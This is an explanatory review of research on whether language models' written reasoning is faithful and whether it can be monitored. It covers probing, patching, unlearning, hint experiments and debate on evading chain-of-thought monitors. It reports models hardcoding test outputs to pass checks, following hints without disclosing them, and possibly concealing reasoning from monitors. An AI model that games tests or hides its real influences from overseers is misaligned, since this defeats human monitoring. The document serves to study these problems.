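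In much of the text after the boundary, the model questions or rechecks its answer. A check that finds no mistake won't change the answer, but that doesn't mean the check is just for show, since it might have caught a mistake if there had been one. To find out whether a model's checks work, an experimenter would have to look at cases where the first answer was wrong.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern in nine models and seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which takes the step that turns a network's final layer into word probabilities and applies it to earlier layers. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model wrote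 reasoning that barely changed the internal signal.

A threshold of 0.3 is low, since a model guessing between two answers could pass it, but moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference. Li and colleagues got better evidence by replacing those steps with other text. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

### Answers that form in the writing

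Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, what is A?" The model has to find that C is 3, then B is 5, then A is 6. They trained a separate probe for each variable at each layer and token, using 10,000 examples per probe.

The table shows the best accuracy that any probe reached for Qwen2.5-7B. The first row comes from the simplest problems and the others from the hardest.

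| Calculations needed to find the value | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (the question states it) | 100% | 100% |
| One | 51% | 100% |
| Two | 23% | 100% |
| Three | 18% | 100% |

The researchers tested nine models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters on problems that took two calculations. Before the reasoning, no probe predicted the final answer more than 26% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. These probes can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form, so a low score doesn't prove that the answer was absent. But the same kind of probe predicted the answer almost perfectly a few lines later.

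Kudo and colleagues confirmed this with activation patching. They ran the model on two problems with the same layout but different numbers, and copied internal activity from the first run into the second, one equation and four layers at a time. If the model then gave the first problem's answer, the copied activity had carried the information behind it. The answer often switched when they copied activity from the written reasoning, but rarely when they copied it from the question. Patching worked best at the last place where the text stated the needed number. To change the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", for instance, they had to alter the activity around "B = 5".

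The researchers kept the written text fixed during patching, so the model could always read the earlier results and had little need to return to the question. Patching alone therefore shows that models use written steps when they are available, but not that the steps are necessary. The probes provide much of the missing evidence of necessity for these models and problems. A larger model might complete more of the reasoning in a single pass, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it chained two or three facts without writing anything.

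Kudo and colleagues think the results of Cox and colleagues are compatible with theirs. A model can judge a sentence about Messi from what it knows about sport, but it has to work through a chain of sums. Cox's probes also performed poorly on the logic questions, which, like the sums, need several steps. Goodfire's contrast between recall questions and hard science questions fits this distinction, as does the limit on how many sequential steps a network can carry out before it has to write something down.

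Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model family than on the task. Li and colleagues found that written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most on the tasks where the text and the internal signal agreed least (a correlation of −0.42). We would expect the opposite if easy questions were the only source of disagreement. But the correlation depends heavily on one set of planning problems and isn't significant when calculated from ranks. On those problems, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 98.3% correctly, while its text and internal signal agreed on only a third of the steps.

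These findings can all be true if a problem's difficulty mostly determines whether the answer is available before the model writes, while training determines how much the model keeps writing after it has the answer. A model might need its first five sentences to solve a planning problem and then write twenty more because of its training. The reasoning as a whole would be causally necessary for the answer, even though the model could have left out most of the sentences.

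### The mediation index

Probes and forced answers show when an answer becomes available, but not whether it came through the text. *Bypassing the Rationale* tries to measure that with what it calls the CoT Mediation Index. The measurement goes like this:

1. Run the model on the question with written reasoning, and record the log-probability of the answer, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability.
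2. At one layer, overwrite the activity at the reasoning tokens with activity from a run that had no reasoning. The amount by which the log-probability falls is the reasoning drop.
3. Do the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning. The amount by which it falls this time is the control drop.

The index is

*CMI* = (reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop),

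and it counts as 0 if the result is negative.

Suppose the log-probability starts at −1.0 (a probability of about 37%). Overwriting the reasoning tokens lowers it to −3.0 (about 5%), so the reasoning drop is 2.0. Overwriting random tokens lowers it to −1.5, so the control drop is 0.5. The index is (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

| Reasoning drop | Control drop | Index |
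|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 1 |

In the second case, the reasoning tokens matter a great deal, but the index is zero because the other tokens matter just as much. In the third, overwriting the reasoning makes the answer only 0.2% less likely, yet the index is at its maximum, because the method sets it to zero only for even smaller drops. The index therefore measures only how much more the reasoning matters than the rest of the prompt.

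A low value is also ambiguous because, as the paper acknowledges, the network's early layers may copy the relevant information from the reasoning tokens to other tokens. Overwriting the reasoning tokens at a later layer would then have no effect, even though the answer depended on the reasoning.

The paper describes a low index as a possible sign that a model bypassed its reasoning. It reports an average index of 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, 0.0065 for Phi-4, a model nearly four times as large, and exactly zero for Qwen3-4B. Across 20 grade-school maths problems, the index for an older chat model ranged from 0 to 0.87 and was zero on five.

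The experiments don't support much of that. Each test used only 10 or 20 questions, and in most of them the models hadn't written the reasoning. The reasoning for the maths problems and the general-knowledge questions came from the datasets. The prompt for a set of questions about common misconceptions contained no reasoning, only the sentence "Let's think step by step", so one would expect an index near zero. The results may show how much these models use supporting text supplied by others, but that is a different question from whether they rely on their own reasoning.

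### Copying reasoning into a direct answer

Patching can also go the other way, from a run with reasoning into one without. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve grade-school maths problems with written reasoning. They then asked for a direct answer to the same problem, copied in the activity from a single reasoning token at a single layer, and let the model continue. Without patching, Llama got 8.7% of problems right when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning. At least one patched attempt was right on 99.5% of problems, including most of those Llama had got wrong with reasoning.

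The "at least one attempt" standard is easier to meet because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers. A text of 150 tokens would give a model with 32 layers about 2,400 chances. Individual patches succeeded about a fifth to a third of the time, depending on the layer, which is still far above 8.7%. The content of the copied activity also mattered. When the researchers took patches that had worked and replaced the copied activity with random numbers of the same overall size, only 20.7% still worked.

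Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single tokens can carry enough information to solve the problem. But the patched models often started writing out their reasoning again, even though the prompt called for only an answer. After a patch, Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, which is hardly better than without a patch. So the copied activity may mostly have caused the model to reason, after which it solved the problem in the usual way.

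Other details fit this reading. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, even though the model had calculated the least by then. Copying a single early position at one layer was enough to recover 80% of the problems when the model had room to write, which is close to its normal accuracy with reasoning. Some patches may have carried over real answers, since those from the last quarter made bare final answers right 15.3% of the time. But the experiment seems to show that these models mostly still needed to write before answering.

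### Unlearning a single step

A model can often reconstruct a deleted sentence from what it knows, so Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, removed that knowledge from the model. They took one step of a model's reasoning, trained the model until that step became less likely, and asked the question again with no written reasoning. They did this separately for every step, and counted the reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one step changed the direct answer.

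For example, a model might be asked which object refracts light and write, in one reasoning step, that eyeglasses are a great example. If the model no longer chooses eyeglasses after unlearning that step, the step presumably expressed something it had been using.

This tests whether the reasoning describes knowledge that the model also uses when it answers directly. It doesn't test causal necessity, because the model answers without the reasoning in its input. Reasoning could pass the test even if the model didn't need to write it to reach the answer.

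Tutek and colleagues regard the score as a minimum, because a model with several good reasons for an answer may keep it after losing one. That holds only if the changes in the answer come from losing the step. They checked that unlearning left most answers to other questions alone, but Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, ran a more direct check. They had the model unlearn an irrelevant sentence instead, or the original step with its words shuffled. These are their averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four sets of questions:

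| What the model unlearned | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The steps of its reasoning | 36.3% |
| The same steps with the words shuffled | 24.7% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 22.1% |

In the eyeglasses example, the answer also changed when the model unlearned a sentence about things taking decades to decompose. Well over half of the apparent effect could be a side effect of the training. That leaves 14 points that depend on unlearning relevant content, and about 12 that depend on more than its vocabulary. The differences were much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model, perhaps because larger models have more ways to reach the same answer.

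Longer reasoning also scored higher, but so did the irrelevant sentences that replaced it. Each extra step gives the researchers another chance to disturb the answer, so the original score would have made long reasoning look more faithful than it was.

### Training the answer to go through the text

Researchers can also try to make models rely on their text more. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, argue that information from the question should reach the answer by way of the reasoning, and that training usually does nothing to discourage a shortcut. They start from ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, and alter only how the network learns from each attempt. They tried four methods:

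- **Update mask:** While the network is learning from an attempt, the answer tokens can't read the question directly.
- **Gradient mask:** The answer tokens can read the question, but the network doesn't learn from that connection.
- **CoT gradient:** Only the activity at the reasoning tokens contributes directly to changes in the network.
- **Adversarial training:** The researchers disturb the network's representation of the question, and train it to cope with the disturbance.

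These restrictions apply only during training, in the hope that the model will keep putting the information it needs into the text afterward.

In the first experiment, a small Gemma model did arithmetic with hints from a "Stanford professor" that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hints but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention the hints much more often, and the CoT gradient method also made it considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

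Those mentions are weaker evidence than they look, because Jia and colleagues counted any reasoning that contained the hinted number, and a model that does the sum itself will also write that number when the hint is right. They got better evidence by changing the hinted number in either the question or the reasoning. With ordinary training, the answer came to depend more on the number in the question, but with three of the four methods it depended at least about as much on the number in the reasoning.

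The second experiment gave models faulty code to repair and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The models soon learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of a hidden set. After ordinary training or the gradient mask, the table almost never appeared in the reasoning. The other three methods made it appear much more often, though the models still cheated.

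For the third, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without any hints and added wrong hints afterwards. The CoT gradient method didn't make the model less likely to follow them. But the model explicitly acknowledged the hints as often as before, whereas ordinary training made it do so less often. Accuracy without hints was the same for both methods, so the extra openness didn't reduce it in this case.

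Jia and colleagues also developed several general measures to track the flow of information without relying on hints. They checked these on two models, one of which acknowledged hints 89% of the time and the other 54%. By most of the measures, the first model was more faithful. The exception was a measure of how much the answer changes when the model can't see its reasoning, which was lower for the first model. The researchers treat this as a flaw in the measure, but it could also mean that the first model needed its reasoning less.

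### When the test changes the mechanism

All experiments that overwrite something depend on the model working the same way afterwards. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, suggests that the model may instead work differently after the change.

Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. For example, it added 111 + 435 by writing 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. When they changed the second 511 to 611, the model should have written 641 next if it was using that number. On average, it followed the altered number only 39% of the time. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original answer about half the time.

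When the researchers let the model continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 texts they labelled by hand, which suggests that the steps were not mostly for show. In another 10%, it made up a step that turned the error into part of a valid calculation. For example, after an altered digit changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500, it subtracted 325 to get back to the right total. In 13%, it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the right answer. It followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3%.

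Kang and colleagues therefore propose that the model normally uses its written steps, but detects when one is wrong and switches to another way of finding the number. To test this, they made the same change inside the network, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when the change was in the middle layers (5 to 19), and mostly kept the original when it was in earlier or later ones. On their account, a change in the early layers leaves the model time to detect the error and stop relying on that number, while a change in the middle layers comes too late for this correction but early enough to affect the answer.

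A change in the late layers would fail on almost any theory, because the network has already read the number by then, so the result in the early layers is more informative. That result fits the idea that the model detects the error. But the original numbers are still in the question and the earlier steps, and the network may combine all of this evidence without detecting anything. The researchers forced the network to route information between tokens as it does in undisturbed runs, and report that this also changed which causes the answer depended on.

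If planted errors prompt the model to switch to a backup method, they will make written reasoning look less important than it normally is. Backups are easy to find for adding three-digit numbers. On a problem that the model can't solve without writing, it may detect the error just as quickly but still have to redo the work in the text.

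## Whether necessary reasoning reveals what influenced the answer

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may leave out something that changed the answer. Most of the evidence on such omissions comes from hint experiments, in which researchers add a suggested answer to a question, pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the suggestion.

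### Hints that models don't mention

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this approach well known. In one version, the correct answer was (A) in every worked example in the prompt. According to nostalgebraist's summary in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, features like this changed the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

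Two years later, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with several kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and fake metadata that contained an answer. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. On average, the models wrote more when they left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers hoped that a model would become more open about what influenced its answers if it learned to make better use of its reasoning, so they trained an earlier version of Claude on hard maths and coding problems. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned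 the hint less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. The higher rates may not reflect progress, because DeepSeek-R1, one of the 12, scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier test. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint.

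The choice of judge matters a lot. Young scored the same 10,276 responses in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software counted any text with a telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| Hint | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to phrases and panel |
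|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give very different results for hints that cite a professor's opinion. The models apparently repeated the opinion nearly every time, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified them as treating it as a reason in only about half of these cases. A mention is enough to warn a reader that the prompt contained a hint, but it doesn't explain why the model answered as it did.

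Young also asked each question only once with a given hint and once without, so some of the switches probably happened by chance. If 20 of 100 switches would have happened without the hint, even a model that always disclosed a hint's influence would mention it in only 80. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Its hints always point to wrong answers, and it includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint.

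Whether a hint is helpful also matters to how often a model mentions it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that follows a harmful hint has to explain a strange answer, whereas a helpful hint agrees with an argument the model could have made anyway.

### The argument from necessity

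Anthropic acknowledged that its questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, and that models might find it harder to leave out their real reasons on harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues developed this idea in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). With two conditions that Korbak and colleagues spell out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

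1. In the experiments where models failed to mention a hint, they didn't need written reasoning to use it. They could read the suggested option and choose it in a single forward pass.
2. Their reasoning could therefore have been a post-hoc rationalisation of an answer they had already computed.
3. If a model can't do something in a single pass, it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back.
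4. Someone who reads those steps can see what the model is doing, as long as it keeps reasoning in ordinary language.
5. The most dangerous behaviour requires extended reasoning.
6. So monitoring should be reliable where it matters most.

The third premise is well supported, at least for tasks that need many sequential steps. The fourth is weaker, because the steps a model has to write may not include what the reader wants to know. Whether the fifth holds depends on the behaviour, since deliberately underperforming on a test may take far less reasoning than planning a complicated cyberattack.

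Emmons and colleagues tested the argument by making the hint hard to use. They gave Gemini models graduate-level science questions with no hint, with a simple hint that stated a wrong answer in the metadata, or with a complex hint that the model had to decode. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They chose the answer suggested by a complex hint about as often as they chose it with no hint. When they did follow a complex hint, they worked it out in their written reasoning.

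Dhoot (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families in the forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. In one complex hint, the answer is (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C. Dhoot used 60 questions that each model could answer correctly at least sometimes, so that it would be less likely to pick the hinted option just because it didn't know the answer.

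All 11 models followed simple hints to a wrong option, without saying so, more often than they chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

Dhoot notes that these results don't show whether the models were unable to use the complex hints secretly or just less inclined to use them. A model that rarely follows a hint has few chances to conceal that it did. GPT-5.5 concealed simple hints the most even though it followed them less often than Gemini 3 Flash, which followed them more than any other model and was about average at disclosing them.

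Dhoot then compared each model's accuracy at decoding hints with and without written reasoning, to measure whether it needed to write. The result depended on the model as well as the hint. Most models needed to write to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed to write even for simple logic puzzles that almost all the others could solve without writing. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer model still needs the written reasoning an older one needed.

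Concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and decoding task, including those where the model could have decoded the hint silently. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it weakens the evidence for the argument from necessity. If models show their working on arithmetic hints whether or not they need to, they may reveal complex hints partly out of habit. Korbak and colleagues call this habit a propensity to think out loud, and warn that it is generally less robust than necessity. Dhoot suspects that it comes from later stages of training, and that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

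### Four levels of necessity

In these experiments, the model had to write out its reasoning to use the hint. Bürger and colleagues asked what happens when a model needs written reasoning for some other part of the task. They use the definition of monitorability from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated on a test or whether a patient's age influenced its diagnosis.

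Bürger and colleagues then distinguish four levels of necessity. Each level meets all the conditions of the levels below it.

| Level | Condition | Example: a patient's age influences a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model need not depend on its reasoning at all | The case is so easy that the model can diagnose it immediately |
| 1 | The model can't reach the answer without its reasoning | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
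| 2 | The model can't process the property separately from that reasoning | Age slightly biases many of the written steps |
| 3.*m* | The model needs at least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the property | The model has to reason at length about the patient's age |

The levels show why a hard task doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch misbehaviour. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that has to reason at length to understand a programming problem and realise it can't solve it honestly. It may then cheat by writing the expected test results into its program, which takes no further reasoning. This is Level 1, because the model needed its reasoning for the output but not for the cheating. At Level 2, the possibility of cheating subtly affects the model's reasoning about the problem, without the model stopping to consider it. Only Level 3 involves cheating so complicated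 that the model has to plan it over many consecutive passes.

### Counting undisclosed influences

Bürger and colleagues measure disclosure by comparing how often a model gives a particular answer, usually the correct one, with and without some fact in the question. Let *a* be the rate with the fact and *b* the rate without it. Let *d* be the share of these answers, among those given with the fact, for which the reasoning uses the fact. Then

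total effect = *a* − *b*,

*R* = (*a* − *b*) / *a*,

monitorability score = *d* / *R*, or 1 if that is smaller.

*R* is the minimum share of the answers that the fact influenced, estimated in the same way as for hints.

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 600 of 1,000 attempts when the question gives the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when it doesn't. The total effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At least 200 of the 600 correct answers depended on the patient's sex, so *R* is 200/600, or about 0.33. If the model uses the patient's sex in its reasoning for 5% of the correct answers, or 30 of them, the score is 30/200 = 0.15. The true share of influenced answers that disclose the influence may be lower, since *R* is a minimum and some of the 30 disclosures may be in answers that the patient's sex didn't influence.

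To test reasoning at Level 1, the researchers included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer when forced to answer directly. It couldn't have settled on that answer beforehand and then written a justification. This requires hard questions with many possible answers, so that the model rarely gets them right by luck. They used three sets:

- thyroid patients with one of 10 diagnoses
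- invented patients with one of 48 medical conditions
- Olympic athletes from 14 sports, where the model had to name the sport from facts such as height and host city

For each fact, the researchers deleted the sentence that stated it and ran the model again. They kept only facts with an estimated total effect above 0.08. Random variation will push some facts with weak effects over that threshold, so using the same responses to calculate the scores would exaggerate *R* and make the model look less transparent than it is. They therefore used one batch of 1,000 responses to select the facts and a fresh batch to calculate the scores.

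Another model judged whether the reasoning used each fact. Repeating the fact in an opening summary didn't count, but saying that it made a diagnosis more or less likely did. The model's judgments matched the researchers' labels at least 93% of the time.

### Sex and thyroxine

On the thyroid cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never disclosed either influence, even when it couldn't have answered without its reasoning. It also often failed to disclose the influence of age and sex on its answers about the invented patients.

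These percentages are averages over patients the researchers selected because the fact made a substantial difference, not over all the correct diagnoses. The reasoning hardly ever showed the influence of sex in these cases, but sex may have made no difference for many other patients.

The meaning of the thyroxine result is also somewhat uncertain. A typical prompt contains the sentence "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use." Deleting it removes information but also shortens a long list of similar sentences. Bürger and colleagues guard against quirks of a single prompt by requiring an effect in more than five patients with the same diagnosis. This check would miss a side effect of deletion that was much the same in every prompt. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one of similar length would help, as would changing "male" to "female" instead of deleting the patient's sex.

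The experiment also suggests that rationalisation may not explain all the cases in the older hint experiments where models didn't mention the hint and Emmons and colleagues attribute this to rationalisation. A model that is only rationalising a hinted answer should be able to give that answer without reasoning. With reasoning, however, the two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, sometimes gave hinted answers that they would almost never have given without it, and they didn't always mention the hint.

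### Where the influence enters

These omissions could still be at Level 1, with the patient's sex affecting the answer straight from the question. To check for this, Bürger and colleagues measured the direct effect of each fact on patients with one of the thyroid diagnoses, a mild form of underactive thyroid:

1. Have the model reason about the patient without the fact.
2. Force an answer at 20 evenly spaced points in the reasoning, and find the earliest point after which the most probable answer stays the same.
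3. At that point, put the fact back into the question while keeping the earlier reasoning and the internal activity behind it unchanged.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct diagnosis changes.

If the model could add the patient's sex at the end, this direct effect should be about as large as the total effect. The direct effect was about 7% as large for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence seems to have entered while the model was reasoning, which would put these omissions at Level 2.

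The researchers kept the internal activity fixed because otherwise the network would reprocess the same words with the patient's sex in its input, and this new fact could affect how it represented them. When they kept only the words fixed, the direct effects were about 8% and 22%. The wording of the reasoning therefore didn't carry all of the thyroxine query's influence, even if the process of writing it did.

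The timing of the test may make the direct effect look too small. Once a model has reached a diagnosis, one more fact may not change it, although the same fact could have affected the diagnosis slightly earlier. Forcing an answer much earlier wouldn't solve this, because the model wouldn't yet have done enough reasoning to reach the correct diagnosis. The averages also come from only 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query, though each had 1,000 pieces of reasoning.

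Bürger and colleagues suggest three explanations for the omissions. The fact may slightly bias many steps, much as Macar and colleagues found when they transplanted hinted reasoning. The model may use the fact without saying so, for instance by judging a laboratory value against the normal range for men. Or it may reason about the fact internally and write about something else. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

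### How far the result goes

The largest model that Bürger and colleagues tested had 31 billion parameters. Sampling so many responses took about 5,000 hours of computing on powerful graphics processors, which made testing larger models impractical. More capable models might describe their reasoning more fully, or they might do more of it without writing it down.

The tasks were also harmless, and the model had no reason to hide the patient's sex. The results show that a monitor can miss an influence even without deception, but not how a model would behave if it were trying to deceive someone.

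The score also depends on the idea that reasoning should disclose the key factors behind an answer, and Bürger and colleagues admit that "key" is vague. They assume that any fact with a large enough total effect is a key factor in the answers it influenced. But a fact could raise the rate of correct diagnoses from 40% to 60% just by changing the outcome of many close decisions. Whether a good explanation should mention such a fact depends partly on what the reader needs.

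A model could also get a perfect score by listing every fact as an influence on every answer. The method can't penalise false disclosures because it can establish that a fact influenced at least a certain share of answers, but not that the fact had no influence on a particular answer.

Bürger and colleagues didn't test Level 3, but they conjecture that reasoning does become monitorable there if the model has to devote enough consecutive passes to the property. This would reconcile their results with those of Emmons and colleagues, whose complex hints probably required several steps of reasoning about the hint itself. They also assume that the reasoning is legible, that the model can't easily control what it writes, and that nobody has trained it to satisfy a monitor. These conditions matter because a model can sometimes compute one thing while writing another, as it does with filler.

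### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A network's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any short account in English has to leave most of it out. On this view, reasoning that omits a hint may be accurate but incomplete about how the model reached its answer.

They offer three kinds of evidence. In their mediation analysis, reasoning that didn't seem to mention a hint still carried some of the hint's influence. They also applied two other faithfulness tests to responses that had failed the usual hint test. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many cases, and up to 60% for one small Llama model. Unlearning a reasoning step changed the answer even more often in the Llama models, but that is weak evidence, since Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning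 irrelevant sentences can change answers too. Both tests measure whether the reasoning affected the answer, not whether it disclosed the hint.

For the third, they had models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, the chance hardly rose for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the rise with the professor hint suggests incompleteness, because extra attempts wouldn't help a model that was truly unfaithful.

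But the chance of at least one mention cannot fall with more attempts. If a model mentions the professor in a random 10% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If it mentions the metadata in 0.1% of its responses, the chance is still only 1.6%. The different curves could therefore just reflect different rates of disclosure. Someone monitoring a model also usually has to judge the response it gave, so a disclosure that would have appeared on another attempt doesn't help much.

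The thyroid results support part of Zaman and Srivastava's case. Qwen3-8B needed its reasoning to reach the correct diagnosis, and most of the influence of the patient's sex seems to have come through that reasoning. The reasoning wasn't simply a justification for an answer the model already had. It could accurately describe the steps that produced the diagnosis but omit the influence of the patient's sex on those steps.

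Their test of repeated attempts gives a less favourable result. Bürger and colleagues collected at least 1,000 responses for each patient, and the model almost never gave sex as a reason. If the model left sex out only because each response had room for some of the relevant factors, sex should have appeared more often across so many attempts. This looks more like the result for metadata hints, which Zaman and Srivastava don't attribute to incompleteness. But it doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the model might consistently leave out the same minor influence.

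The disagreement is partly about what "unfaithful" means. Under Barez and colleagues' strict definition, reasoning that omits something important is unfaithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that safety analysis may not need reasoning to represent every step accurately, which is a very high bar. It suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that models use for memory and planning, rather than as an account of how they think.

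A scratchpad can help a model reach its answer but omit what a particular reader needs to know. For example, a doctor might not mind if the scratchpad didn't mention that Qwen3-8B used a patient's sex only to pick the right normal range for a laboratory value. But the doctor would need to know if the patient's sex made the model rate the same symptoms as less serious, and the reasoning could look just as complete without mentioning this.

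## Whether the tests measure what they claim to

Tests of written reasoning need the same checks that psychologists make before they trust a new depression questionnaire. Psychologists check whether its scores match experienced clinicians' diagnoses, agree with other questionnaires, and stay much the same when someone else does the scoring. For tests of written reasoning, comparing their results with the truth is the hardest check, because nobody has a complete account of how a model reached its answer.

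### Building a known truth

One way round this is to give a model reasons that the experimenter already knows. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by editing facts. For the question of whether Rihanna is a singer, one version of a model is given the false information that she is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score, which random scoring would do half the time.

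Zaman and Srivastava tried this with four kinds of question and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the main experiments, they made the edits by stating the false facts in the prompt. The table shows how often the four tests from 2023 ranked the faithful explanation higher on two kinds of question.

| Test | Checking facts, Qwen | Checking facts, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
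|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 75.2% | 41.6% | 46.8% | 28.6% |
| Filler | 82.4% | 28.0% | 43.2% | 26.6% |
| Added mistakes | 49.3% | 40.5% | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| Rewording | 56.1% | 56.3% | 60.9% | 58.1% |

No test was reliably better than guessing across all the questions and models. Rewording came closest, scoring above 50% in all eight comparisons, though significantly so in only five. The filler test did well on facts with Qwen but worse than guessing with Gemma.

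These results are damaging if the tests are meant to tell true explanations from false ones, but less so if they only measure whether a text affects the answer. In the filler test, the score is how much less probable the answer becomes when dots replace the explanation. The dots are much the same for both explanations, so the test mostly favours whichever explanation makes "no" more probable. "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" could easily raise that probability as much as the true reason does. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so the scores don't show how the tests perform on reasoning that a model produced.

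The test also assumed that the faithful explanation was known, which may not have been true for a set of analogies. An edited model should assign a higher probability to its own reason than to the other version's reason. It did for nearly all the pairs about facts, but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs.

In 2026, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva instead used tasks on which a model's output can reveal which intermediate calculations it must have made. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that discusses their work, objects that this way of establishing the truth is tied to particular tasks, so the results may not generalise to other tasks or models.

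Another option is to have people label the reasoning. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models and mark the unfaithful ones. They then scored eleven detection methods out of 100 on how well they found the unfaithful reasoning while avoiding false alarms. Language models acting as judges generally did best. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the best judge scored 77.7, while early answering scored 48.6 and random guessing 35.4.

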